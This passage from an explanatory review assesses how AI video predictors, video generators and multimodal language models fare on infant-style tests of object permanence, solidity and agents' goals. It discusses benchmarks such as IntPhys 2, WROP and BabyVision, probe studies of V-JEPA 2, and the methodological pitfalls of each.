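Realistic scenery is a less convincing explanation. The scene with the ball was deliberately plain, with bright colours and a fixed camera. Both versions of V-JEPA also scored lower on the easy videos than on the hard ones, and lower with fixed cameras than with moving ones. These groups of videos are small, so the differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that clutter or camera movement was the main obstacle. For Cosmos, the pictures do seem to have been a problem. When Bordes and colleagues decoded its representation of one video, the ball was missing from some frames where the original video showed it in plain view, so the test can't show whether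 Cosmos would expect a hidden ball to persist.

V-JEPA may also never have had a concept of object permanence. Its results on hidden changes in IntPhys show that it retains some information about objects that are briefly hidden. It could have object permanence but a poor memory, or it could just have learned to predict that things reappear within a second or two. The surprise curves fit both explanations. A better test would keep IntPhys's plain scenes and gradually lengthen the time the object is hidden. IntPhys 2 changed the scenery, the cameras and how long objects stay hidden all at once, so it can't separate their effects.

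Memory probably accounts for most of the fall. But object permanence applies however long an object is hidden, and V-JEPA seems to succeed only when objects are hidden briefly. Its 98% on IntPhys is therefore good evidence that it has short-lived expectations about hidden objects, but much weaker evidence that it has learned object permanence as a general principle.

### Results from 2026

Most of the 2026 work on IntPhys 2 trains a classifier on a network's internal representations instead of using its surprise score. Accuracy on individual videos has remained modest. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports about 58% for V-JEPA 2, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55% to 68% for a range of video generators and encoders. Punzo and colleagues got 73.9% of complete sets right with a more elaborate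 classifier and an older model related to VideoMAEv2. That is well above the 17% expected by chance under their strict rule, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples of possible and impossible videos.

In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) report a score close to the human level, using four networks trained only on still images. They passed each frame through a network separately, treated the representations as points along a path, and measured how irregular the path was. In each pair of videos, they counted the one with the more irregular path as impossible. Each network alone got 59% to 62% of pairs right, but a combination of all four got 93.3%.

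The combined figure is doubtful. According to the paper, the most confident network decides each pair. Yet on 18 pairs from other experiments, the individual networks each got between 9 and 11 right, while the combination got all 18. This would be expected if a pair counted as correct whenever any of the four networks was right, but under that rule four independent random guesses would score about 94%. The paper's results for single networks are also inconsistent. One network scores 62% overall but only 50% to 53% at each level of difficulty. Internò and colleagues say that their method detects a correlate of physical plausibility, and they don't claim that the networks represent physics.

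*LikePhys* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested whether video generators assign a higher likelihood to a possible video than to a matched impossible one. The generators struggled with complex motion, but larger ones tended to do better.

Without training on labelled examples, video predictors and image encoders still reach pairwise scores of only about 60% at best on IntPhys 2, apart from the combined result in *GEOPHYS*. The table's language model scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do on IntPhys 2 in late 2026, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

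## Control experiments and measurements inside the models

A video predictor may have a larger error for an impossible event only because the event's movement is harder to predict. As with the matched sets of four videos, researchers can check this by showing the same movement in a setting where it is possible. They can also look inside the network for information about which events are possible, whether or not that information affects the surprise score.

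### A ball over a platform or a gap

In November 2026, Hristov and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on simulated videos of a ball dropping towards a small platform. The platform was either solid or had a gap under the ball, and a second platform further down caught anything that fell past. The test had four steps:

1. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of a video (12 frames), in which the ball was still in the air.
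2. It predicted the representation of the next three seconds (36 frames).
3. The researchers measured how far this prediction was from each of two endings. In one, the ball stopped at the height of the upper platform, and in the other it fell further.
4. They repeated this with 256 arrangements that varied the ball's size, colour and starting position, the timing of the fall, and the camera position.

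Each ending is possible in one setting and impossible in the other:

| | Ball stops | Ball falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the ball stopped than when it fell, both over the gap and over the platform. The impossible event was therefore more surprising over the gap, as it should be, but less surprising over the platform, where the ball passed through solid matter instead of landing. The average difference between stopping and falling was 0.0069 over the gap and 0.0067 over the platform, so the presence of something under the ball made almost no difference.

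It is unclear why falling had the lower error. V-JEPA 2 may tend to predict that a movement already under way will continue, or a ball at the upper level may be harder to predict for some purely visual reason. In either case, the score did not reflect solidity, which fits V-JEPA's earlier failure on tests of it. Four-month-old infants seem to do better, judging by the looking-time experiment with the shelf.

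A benchmark with only the gap videos would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 understands support. When both settings are included, the two differences nearly cancel out, so the model appears to have no preference on average. Hristov and colleagues therefore recommend checking that impossible events have higher errors within each setting, as well as on average.

They also tested whether a single cut-off could identify impossible videos. They chose the cut-off that worked best on 24 other arrangements and applied it unchanged to the 256. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible videos, was 53.9%, just above the 50% expected by chance. The results in the two settings were very different:

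| | Possible videos wrongly flagged | Impossible videos missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |

The cut-off flagged every video in which the ball landed normally on the solid platform. The experiment used one type of scene with a few colours and camera positions, so it can't show how often V-JEPA 2's error is misleading in general. But one clear reversal shows that a high error doesn't always mean a video violates physics.

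### Still frames, colours and magic tricks

A video in which nothing moves should not be physically surprising. Hristov and colleagues cut 192 simulated clips of objects colliding, toppling and so on into 16-frame windows, then made frozen copies of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. A smaller version of V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for the frozen copies than for the originals. In about 84% of windows, the original's error was no higher than the average for its frozen copies.

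This result is harder to interpret than the one with the ball. Perfectly still footage is probably rare in V-JEPA 2's training videos, so the frozen copies may have been hard to predict because they were unfamiliar. In this test, the encoder also processed all 16 frames before the predictor received its part, so information about the later frames could leak into the prediction. The test shows that the error can be high without any physical event, but it doesn't show how motion affects the error.

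Colour also affects the error, which fell slightly when the researchers shifted the hue of a whole window or darkened it. Making the same changes to only the last four frames had no reliable effect on average. A sudden change of colour could reasonably count as a surprise, because objects normally keep their colour, but a constant tint has no bearing on whether an event is possible.

Predictors that also take an agent's actions as input respond to colour too. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduces one such system and reports that its error rose when objects suddenly jumped to a random place. Hristov and colleagues tested the same system and two others on a simple simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. All three had larger errors when given the wrong action for the outcome, so they do use the action. But when the two changes affected about the same number of pixels by about the same amount,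 a change of hue raised the error more than a wrong action did. For one of the systems, the change of hue raised the error by 0.050 and the wrong action raised it by 0.003.

The particular colour also made a difference. LeWorldModel's error was higher in 233 of 256 trials when the block turned the same blue as the agent than when it turned an orange equally different from its original colour. The model may use blue to help identify the agent, so this sensitivity is not necessarily a fault. But researchers can't attribute a rise in error to physics until they have ruled out colour.

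Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, compared V-JEPA 2's error with people's reactions to filmed magic tricks. They tried three sizes of the model and six ways of reading its response, but none matched the moments people had rated as surprising better than a simple measure of how much was moving. Magic tricks are a hard test because the object often stays hidden for longer than V-JEPA 2 seems able to track it, and a viewer may be surprised by the point of the trick rather than by a visible violation. Still, they are among the few events that people have rated for surprise and that weren't designed with a video predictor in mind.

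### Where probes find information about physics

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations while leaving the network unchanged. If the probe can tell possible videos from impossible ones, the activations contain some information that separates them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can succeed only if the information is easy to extract.

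In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used videos from IntPhys to train probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the largest version of VideoMAEv2. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than chance. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

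The rise came at about the same depth for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. Probes for detecting shuffled frames showed a similar rise, but probes for counting objects or classifying still images did not. The network evidently begins to combine information across time at this depth, which is necessary for judging whether an event is possible but also useful for many other tasks. Smaller versions of VideoMAEv2 did not show a reliable rise.

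### A physics engine inside the network?

Joseph and colleagues also asked whether V-JEPA 2 works like the physics engine that Ullman and Tenenbaum propose for infants, with one short list of quantities for each object that serves every task. The researchers made simple videos of a single ball with a known speed, direction and acceleration, and used probes to test five predictions:

| What a physics engine would do | What the probes showed |
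|---|---|
| Work out acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| Store velocity as horizontal and vertical parts | Speed is readable from the first layers, direction only from about a third of the way through |
| Use the same record of motion for different tasks | The codes for motion direction and plausibility barely overlap |
| Store each quantity compactly | Direction is spread over 40 to 50 dimensions or more |
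| Keep each object's motion in one place | Direction becomes readable from patches all over the frame |

The third finding concerns how much the model's codes for motion and plausibility overlap. In the version of V-JEPA 2 that the researchers examined most closely, each representation is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in this space. Two probes that rely on the same information in the same way will have similar directions, while probes that rely on unrelated information will have directions roughly at right angles. The average angle was about 69° to 75° between the codes for motion direction and plausibility, and 80° to 83° between those for speed and plausibility. The sets of dimensions used by these codes overlapped no more than randomly chosen sets of the same size.

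Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't reuse its record of motion to judge plausibility. The angles between the directions that encode motion and plausibility are weak evidence for this. A ball that vanishes is impossible whether it was rolling left or right, so we have little reason to expect a code for "impossible" to line up with a code for "left". Even a real physics engine would detect the problem by comparing the ball's expected position with its actual one, and the result need not point in the same direction as any of the quantities used to compute it.

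Another experiment gives better evidence that the two codes are separate. In the layers where accuracy rises, the researchers blocked some of the network's attention, which lets each patch take in information from other patches. They scored how well probes could read direction, with 1 being perfect and 0 being no better than always guessing the average.

| Blocked attention | Direction | Possible or impossible | Recognising still images |
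|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| To nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| To patches nearby in both space and time, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking nearby moments reduced judgements of plausibility to about chance, but direction was still fairly easy to read. The other change made direction nearly unreadable but left some information about plausibility. If the network judged plausibility from its record of direction, losing that record should have damaged the judgement at least as much. However, both abilities seem to depend on attention to nearby patches, so they share some machinery.

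The five tests together make a compact, game-like engine unlikely, at least for a single moving ball. They don't rule out a messier system that does a similar job. If Ullman and Tenenbaum are right about infants, V-JEPA 2 probably reaches its judgements in a different way.

### Which training method leaves the most information

Garrido and colleagues credited V-JEPA's high surprise-test scores to latent prediction. Punzo and colleagues used probes to compare networks trained by latent prediction, by filling in missing pixels, and by generating video from noise. They used IntPhys 2 and 4,943 pairs from Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark whose paired videos look alike but have opposite answers. The physics videos in Minimal Video Pairs come from IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel. A pair counts as correct only if the probe gets both videos right.

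They used three kinds of probe, in increasing order of power: a linear probe, a small neural network, and an attention-based probe that can relate different moments of a video. The table compares only the first and last. It shows the percentage of complete sets of four answered correctly for IntPhys 2, where chance is about 17%, and of complete pairs for Minimal Video Pairs, where independent guesses would get 25%.

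| Network | Training method | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent prediction | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Latent prediction | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | Missing pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Missing pixels | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
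| LTX-Video | Video generation | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

The models' ranking depends on the benchmark and the probe. Switching from a linear probe to an attention-based one moves VideoMAE from last to first on IntPhys 2 and LTX-Video from first to last on Minimal Video Pairs. The IntPhys 2 test had only 51 sets, so VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is about four sets. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE networks of the same size, most differences between the training methods were not statistically reliable, although V-JEPA beat VideoMAE on Minimal Video Pairs.

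*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports yet another ranking of the models. On IntPhys and InfLevel, linear probes on video generators did better on average than those on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. Probes on the best generator scored 81%, compared with 71% for the smaller V-JEPA 2. These results give no good reason to think that latent prediction is the only training method that leaves information about physics in a network, or that it is generally the best one.

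Punzo and colleagues also tested whether the probes depended on how events unfold. Repeating a single frame lowered the attention-based probes' scores on IntPhys 2 by 35 to 61 points, so a still image is not enough. Shuffling the frames usually lowered the scores by 16 to 27 points, but the score for V-JEPA 2.1 stayed at 61%. Since that probe did equally well with the frames out of order, it can hardly be relying on an object's path. It may be using some other sign that a video is impossible, such as the presence of both a cube and a cone in a scene that should have only one object.

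### Information present and information used

Joseph and colleagues used a probe to separate possible from impossible events with up to 95% accuracy, while Hristov and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's surprise score could be higher for possible events than for impossible ones. Both results can be right. A probe measures what information is present in the encoder's representation, but the surprise score also depends on how the predictor uses that information and on everything else that affects the size of the prediction error.

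The two measures also use different information. In Joseph and colleagues' experiments, the encoder had processed the whole video, including the impossible event, and people had labeled the impossible videos to train the probe. To produce a useful surprise score, the predictor has to infer what should come next from the start of the video. A network could detect that a ball has vanished without having predicted that it would stay.

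Another difference is that a probe can learn to rely on a few informative numbers, whereas the surprise score counts the errors in all of them equally. Hristov and colleagues measured how far various changes to IntPhys 2 videos moved V-JEPA 2's final representation. Changing a possible video into its impossible counterpart moved it by about 2% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, while changes in hue, brightness or object colour moved it by 8% to 9%. The shift caused by a violation could therefore be enough for a probe but too small to notice in the total error. This is only a possible explanation, because when the researchers used distances like these to predict the errors in the ball experiment, the distances improved little on predictions from the experimental conditions and simple visual measurements.

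Xie and Alanwar give the most direct evidence of information that is present but not used. They hid a ball from V-JEPA 2 and had its predictor fill in the hidden region. They checked whether the result was closer to the encoder's representation of a version of the scene with the ball still there or of one with the ball gone. At the moment the ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to 0%. For a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, the figure averaged 41% from half a second onwards. Copying the last view of the stationary ball would have given 97% to 98%.

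In another test, a box closed over the ball and later opened. A probe on the encoder's representation of the closed box detected whether a ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for three and a half seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its representation of the box can draw on earlier frames that show the ball. When the researchers applied the encoder's probe for a visible ball to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The predictor had access to the information about the ball but hardly used it to fill in the contents of the box.

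A new probe trained on the predictor's output could almost always detect whether the ball had gone into the box, so a weak trace did survive. The way the researchers hid the ball also mattered. When they also hid about 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's training, one of the model's three sizes tracked a moving ball for 1.1 seconds. They suggest that when most of the picture is visible, the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring patches and makes little use of earlier frames. All these scenes came from one simple renderer, so the exact times may not apply to ordinary videos.

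Training a predictor to use the previously unused information was easy. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on simulated scenes with balls and boxes, and it then predicted the ball in every test scene. Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on different layers of the encoder and got the best surprise-test results from the middle layers, where their probes had also done best. V-JEPA 2 seems to fall short in these tests more because its predictor hasn't learned to use information about the object than because that information is missing.

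Training on boxes also raised V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys from 84% to 93%, but similar training without the box task raised it to 94%. Training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 89%, although such scenes could hardly have taught the model that objects persist. About half of the gain apparently came from adapting to simulated scenes. The ranking of these training methods changed with the scoring rule, and Xie and Alanwar conclude that a higher IntPhys score is not in itself evidence of object permanence.

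### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, as Punzo and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and seeing what else changes, but they have to measure the result independently of the probe. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a linear probe on VideoMAE. Adding the probe's weights to the network's activations made the probe classify every video as impossible, and subtracting them made it classify every video as possible. Alam presents this as control over the model's physical reasoning, but adding a probe's weights to its input is bound to raise its score, whatever the network does with the activations. Changing later layers had no effect, which was also inevitable because the probe read an earlier layer.

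Joseph and colleagues used a stricter test when they tried to change the direction of motion that V-JEPA 2 represents. They built the change from one set of videos and measured it with a separate probe trained on another. Changing the activations along a single probe's direction did little, but combining 20 probes reduced the average difference from the target direction to 12°, down from 83°. This shows that other probes could detect the change, but not that the predictor would expect the ball to go somewhere else.

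In Alam's study, the angle between the codes for plausibility and motion direction was 90°, but the angle between plausibility and a random direction was 85°. Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a right angle between two codes can mean little.

### The same problem with infants

A similar problem arose with the rotating-screen experiment, where critics attributed the infants' longer looks to familiarity with the movement. However, Baillargeon's 4.5-month-olds looked longer at the screen's full rotation only when a box was in the way, which is evidence that they related the movement to its surroundings. V-JEPA 2's error was higher for a stopped ball whether or not there was a platform to stop it, so this kind of control gave no evidence that the model did the same.

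Familiarity may make impossible events less surprising to both networks and infants. Xie and Alanwar suggest that their model trained on jumping objects did worse on IntPhys than the one trained on stationary objects because jumps had become less surprising to it. Researchers can test such an explanation by retraining a network, but they can't control everything an infant has seen before the experiment.

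The faint trace of the ball in V-JEPA 2's output also recalls Munakata and colleagues' theory that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees. But while the surprise measure detects knowledge that infants don't yet use in their actions, V-JEPA 2's surprise score can miss information that a probe finds. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network has no information about a hidden object. A successful probe also differs from an infant's long look, because infants react without being told which events are impossible, while a probe learns this from hundreds of labelled examples.

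## Question-answering and video-generation tests

Researchers can also ask a model where a hidden ball is, or have it continue the video. Neither test needs a surprise score or a probe trained on labelled examples. But besides forming an expectation, the model must understand the question and put its answer into words, or generate a convincing scene.

### Questions about core knowledge

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos and tested 230 multimodal language models on them. In one kind of question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model has to choose the ball's location from a list. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers rotated the options and averaged the results.

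The questions cover 12 abilities, which follow Piaget's stages of development more closely than Spelke's core systems. Object permanence and continuity are in the earliest stage, while the latest includes tool use and mechanical reasoning, which are not core knowledge in Spelke's sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the abilities, from earlier stages to later ones:

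| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| Continuity | 79 | 63 | 64 | 61 |
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 74 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 57 |
| Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 55 | 74 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 | 58 |
| Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 | 92 |
| All 12 abilities | 87 | 69 | 75 | 68 |

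On average, the models did worse on abilities that children acquire early than on those they acquire late. Larger models generally did better on the late abilities, but size made significantly less difference on seven of the nine early ones. Larger models did worse on questions about what someone else can see. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no clear advantage. Li and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models lack core knowledge and won't acquire it just by getting bigger.

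The reason for the low scores is less clear. InternVL3-78B did better on object permanence than on mechanical reasoning, so not every model has the same pattern. A model can also get the question about the cups wrong because it loses track of them, even if it treats the hidden ball as still existing. Average accuracy rose by over 6% when the researchers added a short description of the relevant concept to the prompt. They suggest that the description helped models retrieve knowledge they already had, but it may also have given away part of the answer.

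A control experiment, which the researchers call concept hacking, gives better evidence. They paired 45 of the questions with altered versions that had the same wording but the opposite answer. For example, one question involves a bridge that seems to narrow in the distance only because of perspective, and the altered version involves a bridge that really does narrow. A model that has only learned to say that bridges don't narrow will get the first question right and the second wrong.

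Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original questions and worse than chance on the altered ones. Others did the reverse, as if they took every picture at face value. Most scored above chance on both, but unlike people, almost none did about equally well on the two versions. Poor vision alone should bring both scores closer to chance, not below it, so at least some models were probably relying on shortcuts. With only 45 pairs, the experiment can't show which of the 12 abilities were most affected.

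### Puzzles for children

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The same is true of the model scores in *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026), but that study also tested children. Its benchmark, BabyVision, has 388 visual puzzles based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The puzzles include mazes, tangled lines, and shapes to match with their shadows.

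Sixteen adults got 94.1% of the answers right on average. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) had 45 minutes for a shorter test of 20 puzzles. Gemini did better than the typical three-year-old but scored about 20 percentage points below the typical six-year-old. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds. These comparisons with particular ages are rough, because the children all came from one school and 20 percentage points is only four puzzles on a test this short.

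Few of the puzzles resemble experiments with infants. The closest may be counting the blocks in a stack where some blocks hide others. Adults got all of these right, while the best model got 20.5% right. Chen and colleagues suggest that such failures reflect a weak grasp of the scene's structure, including object permanence. But one-year-olds look for hidden toys even though they can't count a stack of blocks, so failure on this puzzle is weak evidence that a model lacks object permanence.

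The researchers' main explanation is that models lose visual detail when they turn a picture into words. In one puzzle, Gemini had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to the right bins. It described the lines in words and confused two of them where they crossed, so it matched two of the three items to the wrong bins.

If models struggle mainly with putting answers into words, they should do better when they can draw them. In a second benchmark, BabyVision-Gen, image generators answered 280 of the questions by marking the picture, such as by tracing a path through a maze. The best of the three generators got 18.3% right, and none solved a single maze, whereas Gemini had solved 30% of the mazes in words. The generators did better at spotting differences, which people would naturally circle, but the best score was 35%, compared with Gemini's 56% in words. The scores aren't directly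 comparable because different systems answered partly different sets of questions, but they provide no evidence that drawing reveals abilities the verbal test missed.

### The strongest models of late 2026

By late 2026, the best models could answer most questions that people find easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, including how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

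The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also measured how often a model answered every variant in a family correctly across repeated attempts. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the top score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each one right would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

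Consistent answers matter as evidence that a model has a concept, because someone who understands that hidden objects persist will expect this of a cube as well as a ball. A model that gets only one of two such questions right may be relying on something superficial, or it may have misread one of the pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers were on questions of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This suggests that misreading was a large part of the problem.

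The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. It also contains only 16 questions on everyday physics, including gravity and object permanence. The high scores therefore show that the best models can answer many easy questions, but they provide little evidence about object permanence.

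Some tests of basic perception are still hard for these models. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), the tested models, which included GPT-6 Astra, scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting, and the best score on visual reasoning was 50.0%. Before GPT-6 Astra's results came in, eight other models had all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three attempts. Poor perception is therefore still a plausible explanation when a language model gives a wrong answer about a hidden object.

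### Continuing a video

Researchers can see what a video generator predicts from the video it produces, without needing a description in words. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called WROP. A generator typically receives the first two and a half seconds of an animation and a text prompt, and must produce the next two and a half seconds. The first part stops before the important event, such as a ball coming out of a tunnel.

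The test has 300 clips, two from each of 150 types of scene. The scenes fall into six families, three for permanence and three for solidity:

| Family | Principle | What the generator should show |
|---|---|---|
| An object passes behind a screen or through a tunnel | Permanence | It comes out with the same colour, size and direction |
| A screen moves across objects that stay still | Permanence | The same objects are in the same places afterwards |
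| A container holds an object | Permanence | The object goes wherever the container goes |
| An object reaches a barrier with a hole | Solidity | It passes through only if the hole is big enough |
| An object loses its support | Solidity | It falls until something stops it |
| Objects collide | Solidity | They move apart, and none merge or vanish |

The barriers are a useful control because the object should stop at some and pass through others. A generator that always keeps the object moving will get some scenes wrong.

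Of the 14 models in the study, four continue the clip from where it stops, three use it as a reference and make a new version of the whole event from the prompt, and seven repaint the existing clip frame by frame. Those seven can't show anything that happens after the clip ends, so a low rating for one of them is little evidence about what it has learned about objects.

Twenty people compared continuations in pairs without knowing which models had produced them. They chose the better one or called it a tie, taking into account how well it matched the prompt, whether the movement looked natural and plausible, and whether objects persisted and stayed solid. From 361 such comparisons, Zhang and colleagues calculated ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If models A and B have ratings of R(A) and R(B), the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is:

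1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The average rating is 1,500, so a model rated 1,724 should win about 78% of its comparisons with an average model. These were the results:

| Model | Method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Makes a new version | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | Makes a new version | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues the clip | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Makes a new version | 1,650 |
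| Runway Aleph 2 | Repaints the clip | 1,518 |
| Wan-VACE 14B | Repaints the clip | 1,507 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Repaints the clip | 1,493 |
| Kling O3 Pro | Repaints the clip | 1,471 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues the clip | 1,457 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continues the clip | 1,453 |
| Cosmos3 Super | Repaints the clip | 1,409 |
| LTX-2.3 Dev | Repaints the clip | 1,399 |
| HY-OmniWeaving | Repaints the clip | 1,269 |
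| MAGI-1 24B | Continues the clip | 1,248 |

Each model took part in only 50 to 52 comparisons, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the top four.

A relative rating doesn't show how often a model is right. If every model let balls roll through walls, one would still come first, perhaps because its balls rolled more smoothly. Both top-rated models made a similar error in a scene where a ball rolls towards a barrier with a hole half as wide as the ball. They let the ball through, which was the most common failure in that scene.

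The details of a failure can also show which ability a model lacks. In one scene, a ball is under the front one of three cups on a turntable, which then makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5's video showed the turn correctly, but then the cup that was now at the front was lifted and the ball was underneath. The ball still existed in the video, but it had stayed in its old place instead of moving with its cup. In another scene, three balls went into parallel tunnels and Gemini Omni Flash's video ended with four balls, which is a plainer failure to keep track of what exists.

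### Training on the test scenes

Zhang and colleagues made the third-placed model, PWM-WROP, by training an existing video generator on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 types of scene as the test. The clips included about 10,000 versions of each type, differing in features such as colour and lighting. None of the other models had been trained on these clips.

PWM-WROP's success therefore shows that a generator can learn how these particular events turn out. It is much weaker evidence that the model has learned a general principle that it could apply to new kinds of events. A better test would leave some types of scene out of the training, much as PLATO's developers left out the test events. The 14 models also did not include the original generator, Cosmos3-Nano, so the ratings don't measure how much the extra training helped. Even a clear gain would not prove that the model had learned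 object permanence, as the similar experiment with V-JEPA 2 showed.

The training seems to have worked better for hidden objects than for contact between objects. PWM-WROP ranked first when a screen moved across stationary objects, but fifth with barriers and eighth with collisions. These rankings are rough because each type of test had only 36 to 96 comparisons, or about 5 to 14 per model.

### How the format affects the result

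The results also depend on who or what judges the answers. Zhang and colleagues used human raters because multimodal language models do poorly on the abilities that WROP tests. Chen and colleagues used a language model to mark the drawings in BabyVision-Gen, and it agreed with human markers 96% of the time for the best generator. But the model could compare each answer with a correct drawing, which is easier than judging whether a new video is physically possible.

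*LikePhys* compares the likelihoods a generator assigns to existing videos, so it needs no raters or newly generated videos. This is an advantage because a generator's output is partly random. A model that usually shows the ball stopping at the barrier might show it passing through in the one video that people rate. The likelihood test avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the model would produce a physically possible event in a video it generates.

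The wording of a question or the details of a video can lead a language model to answer incorrectly, as on IntPhys 2 and GRASP. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept unless researchers have first checked that it can interpret the question and identify what happens in the video.

A right answer can also mislead, because the model could have learned it from text. People have written a great deal about what happens to hidden or dropped objects. GPT-4, for instance, answered most of GRASP's physics questions correctly from written descriptions. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that language models can get 42.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. Li and colleagues' results for tool use may have a similar explanation, since people often write about what tools are for.

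Knowledge learned from text may be all that a user needs, but it is weak evidence that a system would learn to divide the world into objects just by watching it, because the people who wrote the text had already divided it that way. Questions are more informative if the answer depends on details found only in the video, such as which of three identical cups the ball went under. Even then, a model may have learned from text that a ball stays under its cup, and need the video only to follow the cup.

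Video generators can rely less on text, because no description gives the ball's exact position in every frame. But a correct video is weaker evidence that the model predicted the outcome itself when the prompt reveals more of it. This matters most for models that regenerate the whole event from the prompt, as three of the top four in WROP do.

Video generators can also get a test right or wrong because of a general bias. A model that tends to keep objects moving will correctly show a ball coming out of a tunnel, but will also wrongly show it passing through a hole that is too small. V-JEPA 2 may have the same tendency, judging by its errors with the ball and the platform. If so, some apparent successes on permanence and some failures on solidity could have the same cause.

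Generating a video is more like an infant's search for a hidden toy than like looking at an impossible event, because generating and searching both require predicting an outcome before it is visible. Infants seem to pass looking tests of solidity long before they pass search tasks. Similarly, a model that generates a ball passing through a barrier might do better if it only had to compare two finished videos. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same scenes in both formats. If it assigned a higher likelihood to the ball stopping but kept generating videos of the ball passing through, the difficulty would lie in producing the video, and the model could still have some expectation of solidity.

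## Infants and machines compared on agents' goals

Core knowledge is supposed to cover agents as well as objects, but expectations about agents are harder to test. A solid ball should never pass through a wall, whatever it has done before. A person reaching for a toy bear, however, is odd only if that person has always reached for a different toy before. The observer has to learn a particular agent's goal from a few examples and then apply that knowledge when the surroundings change.

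Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues (2021) designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* so that infants and machines could take this kind of test with the same videos. Stojnić and colleagues (2023), largely the same group, showed the videos to 11-month-olds and compared the infants' results with those of three neural networks.

### The six tasks

The videos show a grid from above, with black barriers and a few coloured shapes. One shape, the agent, moves by itself but has no eyes or limbs. Each episode starts with eight familiarisation trials in which the agent behaves consistently. The test then has an expected and an unexpected outcome. As in the rotating-screen experiment, the unexpected outcome usually looks more like what came before. These are the tasks in the form that the infants saw:

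| Task | Familiarisation | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | The objects swap places and the agent follows its object | The agent goes to the old place and the other object |
| Multi-agent | The agent always goes to the same object, in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
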